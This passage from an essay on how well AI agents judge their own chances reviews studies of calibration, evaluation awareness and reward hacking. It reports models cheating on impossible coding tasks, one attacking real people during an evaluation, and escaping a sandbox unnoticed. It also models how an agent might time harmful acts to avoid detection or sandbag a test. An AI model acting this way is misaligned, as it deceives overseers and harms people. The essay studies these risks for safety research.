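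Yang and colleagues found that rescaling improved calibration for all eight of their models and every kind of judgment they tested. In an extreme case, Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence about whether its last action had made progress had an AUROC of just 0.53. After rescaling, these confidence scores all fell within a single narrow band. Their calibration error was 0.03%, close to perfect, but they barely distinguished right judgments from wrong ones.

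### Models from the second half of 2026

Most of the newer models that have been measured are still overconfident. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers removed five conjectures with faulty statements and eight that were already settled, including two that the model had settled while drawing up the list, which left 87.

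*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares the confidence of models acting as research agents with the accuracy of their answers. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to predict their success on 100 tasks in a computer terminal, such as configuring a server.

| Model | Task | Estimate made | Average estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
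| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | Before | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Research questions | After | 98% | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | Before | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | Before | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | Before | 80% | 42% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Its forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70.

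Subtracting the average excess of 0.514 from every forecast would lower the Brier score to about 0.087. Always forecasting the actual success rate would give a score of 0.093. Both corrections use outcomes that nobody knew in advance, but they show that little of the error came from the ranking. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on shared arguments.

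The model probably looked more overconfident than it would have on an ordinary list of conjectures, because it chose only those to which it gave at least a 50% chance of success. If a forecaster's errors are random, the tasks it rates most highly will include many that it has overrated.

The terminal tasks don't have this problem, because the researchers chose them. The three models made similar forecasts on average, although their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. Much of GLM-5.2's better calibration may therefore come from being a stronger agent, not from predicting its own results better. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, their forecasts did differ. GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once.

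Suvarna and colleagues found that all three models gave lower forecasts on a harder set of terminal tasks. The models' success rates fell by more, so their overconfidence grew by two or three percentage points.

The eight models in the household tasks could predict their results to some extent before they started. The AUROC of their initial confidence ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna. But some tasks were as short as waving a hand, while others involved completing several chores in order, so a model could score well by giving longer tasks lower confidence.

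More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence in the newer agents either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents overestimated their final scores on average, that the amount of reasoning made virtually no difference, and that the smallest model was the most overconfident.

Claude Fable 5 was an exception to the general optimism. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that the model was close to calibrated on the research questions when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

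## Does self-assessment make an agent situationally aware or strategic?

An agent could forecast its results as well as Claude Fable 5 did on the research questions and still lack what researchers call situational awareness. It might not know that it is a language model, or that the questions came from a benchmark. It also might not use its forecasts strategically, choosing what to attempt based on what it stands to gain or lose.

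### What an agent can know about itself

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a model's skill at working out which of the facts it has learned apply to itself and its surroundings, and at acting on them. Researchers can test this skill by observing the model's behaviour, and it has nothing to do with awareness in the philosophical sense.

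*Taken out of context* (2023) defines situational awareness more narrowly. A model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and know that all this applies to itself. The last condition is needed because someone could know many facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he himself is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know how laboratories test language models but never use that knowledge in a test, because it doesn't know that it is a language model.

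The narrower definition doesn't mention ability, so an agent could fully meet it without knowing whether it can repair a login service. The broader definition could cover ability, since an agent's chance of success is a fact about the agent, but a model might know that fact without knowing the others the definition covers. It is clearer to treat knowledge of what one is, whether one is being tested and what one can do as separate kinds of knowledge.

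The board-game network that estimates its chance of winning has only the last kind. Its only input is the board, so it can't contain the information that it is a network or that a game is part of a test rather than training.

Language models can be aware of what they are and that they are being tested, yet misjudge their own chances of success. When Barkan and colleagues had models repair software, the instructions told each model that it was an AI agent and that the researchers were evaluating its predictions of success, not its repairs. All the models still overestimated their chances.

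Recognising a test can help an agent estimate its chances, though. Suppose half of an agent's repair tasks come from a benchmark with strict hidden tests, where it succeeds 40% of the time, and half come from customers, where it succeeds 80% of the time. If it can't tell them apart, its best estimate is 60% every time. If it can tell them apart and also knows its success rate on each, it can estimate 40% for the benchmark tasks and 80% for the customer tasks.

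### Recognising a test

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes it as more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, testing both question answering and instruction following. Researchers using SAD had to ask models about their situation, but newer models often bring up their situation in their own reasoning without being asked.

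The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published figures on situational awareness in December 2026. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

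A model can consider whether it is in a test without being able to recognise one. The 96% figure covers only tests, so a model that raised the question in all its work would score just as high. Suppose the model also raised the question in 90% of real jobs, and half of its tasks were tests. Knowing that it had raised the question would then increase the probability that it was in a test from 50% to only 52%. If it raised the question in just 10% of real jobs, the probability would be 91%.

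A figure from Anthropic, which develops Claude, has the same gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity. A judge found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped one of its choices. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. All the transcripts came from audits, so they don't show how often the model treats real work as a test. As cheema points out, they also don't show how much its behaviour changed, or in which direction.

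A model can also be right that it is in a test and wrong about what the test contains. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. So a model may describe its situation correctly when asked and still fail to act on that answer, much as the grid-world agent sometimes walked into walls it had correctly reported.

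A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its behaviour, but describing what the evaluation measured changed it a lot, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects.

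In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an informal experiment on a newer model that supports the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 worked in a coding environment with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. After peralice added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," the figure fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the previous model's rate only from 57% to 53%. The sentence identifies the environment as a benchmark and also states what it measures, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to either. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment.

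None of these results required the models to represent their own abilities. A model could respond this way to the word "benchmark" without estimating its chances of success.

### Test prompts and the value axis

One experiment does connect recognising a test with something that may be a success estimate. It used a 49-billion-parameter model that Hua and colleagues had trained on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI systems. They also trained the model to add type hints to its code when it believed it was being tested and to leave them out in ordinary use.

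Jiang and colleagues gave this model 50 coding questions in two settings. In the test setting, the developer's opening instructions said that the model was connected to Wood Labs. In the deployment setting, they said that it was running on a public chat site. Just before the model began to reply, the researchers measured its activity along the value axis, the direction they had found by comparing text from before and after a player met a hidden criterion. The readings in the two settings were almost the same before Hua's training, but afterward the test readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width, a random test prompt would have a higher reading than a random deployment prompt about 69% of the time.

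If the axis tracks the chance of success, the model represented a higher chance of success in tests, although the coding questions were no easier. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may have come to associate tests with reward, or that the tests may have had a clearer standard of success, since the model had learned that it should add type hints there.

Another of their results suggests a third explanation, that training on a subject can raise readings for that subject. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the school math problems in GSM8K, its readings rose for answers to new GSM8K problems but not for answers to a different set of math problems. Hua's model was also trained on its subject, through many documents about Wood Labs.

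The prompts also differed in the user's wording. In the deployment setting, the user began by saying that the deployment seemed to have gone live. Wording alone can't explain the difference in results, because the model showed no such difference before Hua's training, but the training might have taught it to react to the word "deployment".

The higher readings probably didn't cause the type hints. Steering Qwen3-8B up the value axis led to fewer type hints, whereas this model wrote more of them in tests. It is unknown whether the higher readings changed anything else the model did, or whether they would appear in a model that nobody had trained to behave differently in tests. The axis was also less reliable in this model, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on new criteria, compared with more than 0.95 in Qwen3-8B.

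### Nine contracts in a row

To behave strategically, an agent must use its estimates of success as well as have them. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts. Each model played a software contractor whose goal was to maximise profit. Every contract described a short Python task, and the model earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had passed. It could see the full history when it considered each new offer.

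The researchers had found 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. (They adjusted the selection slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) Nine contracts, each solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The researchers used every pattern once, so each contract had an even chance of being solvable, regardless of the earlier ones.

Let a be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts, and b the share of unsolvable ones. Half the offers are solvable and earn $1 when the model accepts them. The other half lose $1. Declining earns nothing, so

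expected profit per offer = 0.5 × a × 1 + 0.5 × b × (−1) = 0.5 × (a − b)

A model that accepts every task (a = b = 1) or declines every task (a = b = 0) makes nothing on average. One that accepts 80% of the solvable tasks and 60% of the unsolvable ones makes 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or $0.10 per offer. One that accepts all of the solvable tasks and none of the unsolvable ones would make $0.50 per offer. Over nine contracts, these two models would average $0.90 and $4.50.

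All the models remained overconfident to the end, but they differed in what they learned from experience. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than some of them.

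The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting fewer tasks. Their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, measured by AUROC, improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't improve. The formula rewards only the difference between a and b, and accepting fewer tasks can increase that difference even if the model doesn't get better at ranking them. A model that accepts nearly everything makes almost no use of its ranking.

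Suppose a model earns $1 for each accepted task it solves and loses $1 for each one it fails. It forecasts success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75 on four tasks it can solve, and 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 on four it can't. If it accepts every task above 0.5, it accepts all eight and breaks even. If it accepts only those above 0.82, it takes three solvable tasks and one unsolvable one, and earns an average of $0.25 per offer. The forecasts, and therefore their AUROC, are the same in both cases.

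### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose almost rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. To test this, they grouped each model's decisions by how much it had earned so far. In each group, they looked for a threshold estimate above which the model accepted tasks and below which it declined them. The best thresholds correctly separated nearly all the decisions.

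That is weaker evidence when a model accepts almost everything. If it accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of zero will match 95% of its decisions, whatever its forecasts are. The evidence is stronger for the selective models, which often declined. The models also wrote each decision straight after the forecast, on the same line. A model might choose "yes" after writing "90%" because the two go together in text, even if no internal estimate produced both.

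The thresholds also show how the models treated risk. With equal gains and losses, a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any task with a better than even chance. All the models demanded more than that. If a model accepts only above 80%, then at the threshold

0.8 × (weight of gaining $1) = 0.2 × (weight of losing $1)

so it treats a loss as four times as important as a gain. This caution partly made up for the overconfidence, and it explains how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could go with a large drop in the number of contracts it accepted.

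But the same choices could come from a model that doesn't take its own forecasts literally. If its "80%" in practice means about 50%, and the network represents this somewhere internally, then refusing contracts it rates below 80% isn't caution. The same problem applies to the simulated rat that declined when its chance of being right was below 73%, because choices alone can't separate an agent's estimate from its attitude to risk. The models were also instructed to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which makes their choices harder to interpret.

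The experiment also didn't require knowledge specific to each model. All the models had solved the solvable tasks and failed the unsolvable ones, so anyone with a record of one model's results could have made perfect choices for all the others. The experiment therefore tests whether models act on their judgement of difficulty. That judgement is enough for a good deal of strategy, such as declining tasks that every model fails.

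### When honest work seems unlikely to succeed

The contracts let a model decline. An agent that has to finish a job may be able to cheat instead, for example by rewriting the tests that its program should pass. Developers call this reward hacking, and expecting to fail could make an agent more likely to do it.

Let p be the chance that honest work passes the tests, q the chance that a shortcut does, and c whatever cost the agent attaches to the shortcut, because of its training or the risk of discovery. An agent that weighs these up will cheat when

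q − c > p

If q is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the agent cheats when p is below 0.4. If its real chance is 0.2 but it estimates 0.6, it will keep working honestly, and correcting its overconfidence would lead it to cheat. If c is 1, it never cheats, however poor its chances.

The chance of honest success is what matters here. An agent that is about to cheat may expect a full reward, so its value, in the reinforcement learning sense, can be high even on a task that nobody could solve honestly.

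*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty each, with ways to cheat hidden in every game. For most models and games, cheating increased as the game became harder to solve honestly. Harder games can also be longer, which gives an agent more chances to find a way to cheat. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Game length can't explain the Wordle results, though, because the harder levels allowed fewer guesses.

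*ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the opposite pattern on programming tasks where the tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. Models cheated more on tasks that had been easier before the researchers made them impossible. One explanation in the paper is that even cheating on a hard task may first require the model to spend time understanding a large program.

The two results may be compatible. In an impossible version of an easy task, an agent can quickly finish everything else and find that one contradictory test still fails. In an impossible version of a hard task, it may never get far enough to learn that no honest solution can pass. If so, the agent would be most confident of failing on the impossible versions of easy tasks. But neither study asked the models to estimate their chances of success, so this is a guess.

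Not every model cheats when it is certain to fail. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also used impossible coding tasks, with 120 attempts per model. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers described dilemmas to it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 combined attempts. In 238 of them they told the user that the test contradicted the instructions, so they evidently noticed the conflict. In the formula, p was zero for every model, so the difference must have come from q or c, unless some models don't weigh their options this way at all.

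In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026) came closest to measuring expected failure, using the models' internal activations. They extracted a direction for a task going badly from everyday stories that contained no cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, activity along this direction rose as failures accumulated and, on impossible or difficult coding tasks, over the turns before an agent cheated. Steering Qwen moderately against this direction reduced its cheating more than steering against directions for desperation or for the task being impossible.

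A direction that rises with each failure may track how the attempt has gone so far rather than the chance of success. On an impossible task, the chance of honest success is zero from the first turn, so an accurate estimate would stay at zero throughout. The direction for impossibility is closer to an expectation of failure, and steering against it had less effect on cheating. Accumulated setbacks may therefore affect cheating in Qwen more than the odds of success do, unless the impossibility direction was just a poorer measurement.

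When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen more strongly, it began to read failing tests as passing. An agent that believes its program works has no reason to cheat. The moderate steering might have reduced cheating in the same way, by making the model's self-assessment worse, though to a lesser degree. Or, as with the value axis, it might have weakened only the model's reaction to failure.

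In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, the direction distinguished attempts that ended in cheating from those that ended in an honest solution, but not from those that ended in an honest failure. It appears to reflect that an attempt is going badly without determining how the agent responds.

Researchers could test this directly by asking a copy of the agent, just before each decision, how likely it is to succeed without cheating. They could then see whether, among attempts at the same task, the original agent cheated more often when the copy's estimate was low. If they also steered that estimate, they would have to check that the agent still read its test results correctly.

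### Stopping to ask, or choosing when to strike

An agent that judges its chances well can stop and ask an engineer when a repair is going badly. The same ability would help an agent with harmful aims, because failing at many harmful acts has serious consequences for the agent. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which one failed step can lead to detection.

Suppose an agent gains 1 if an act goes unnoticed and loses 9 if someone notices it. The agent gains on average only if the act's chance of success is above 0.9. Suppose also that the agent has 100 opportunities, of which 20 have a 0.95 chance of success and 80 have a 0.5 chance, for an average of 0.59.

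| What the agent believes | Acts attempted | Times caught, on average | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every opportunity has a 0.95 chance | 100 | 41 | −310 |
| Every opportunity has a 0.59 chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true chance of each | 20 | 1 | +10 |

The overconfident agent does the most damage, but people catch it early. The agent that makes perfectly calibrated forecasts but can't tell good opportunities from bad ones does nothing. Only the agent that can also tell them apart profits, and people catch it just once.

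Overconfidence also makes sandbagging, deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test, harder. Suppose a model wants to score 45 out of 100 and believes it could get 90. It tries to answer a random half of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If it can solve only 60, it will score 30. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their target by a wide margin, and think evaluators would probably notice.

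A measure of self-assessment would make some of AISI's December figures easier to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that frontier models are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them. In one experiment that 凤凰网 describes, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. With the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

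That 45% leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, 64% of the total. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model could opt out, like the animals that declined hard trials. Mythos 5.2 might have refused for reasons unrelated to its chances, such as its training against harmful acts, and then the 45% would reflect its skill at escaping. Or it might have refused more often when escape was hard. The escapes that required the most complicated steps nearly always raised an alarm, so avoiding those would have raised its success rate. To find out, researchers would need to compare its refusal rates across levels of difficulty.

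For people who oversee agents, accurate self-assessment is reassuring only in an agent whose aims they already have reason to trust.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits several of these risks, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly. In the example with 100 opportunities, better calibration alone would move an agent from the first row of the table to the second, where it stops attempting the act. The agent would need better discrimination to reach the third row, though Sonnet 3.5's contracts show that an agent may already have some of this ability without using it.
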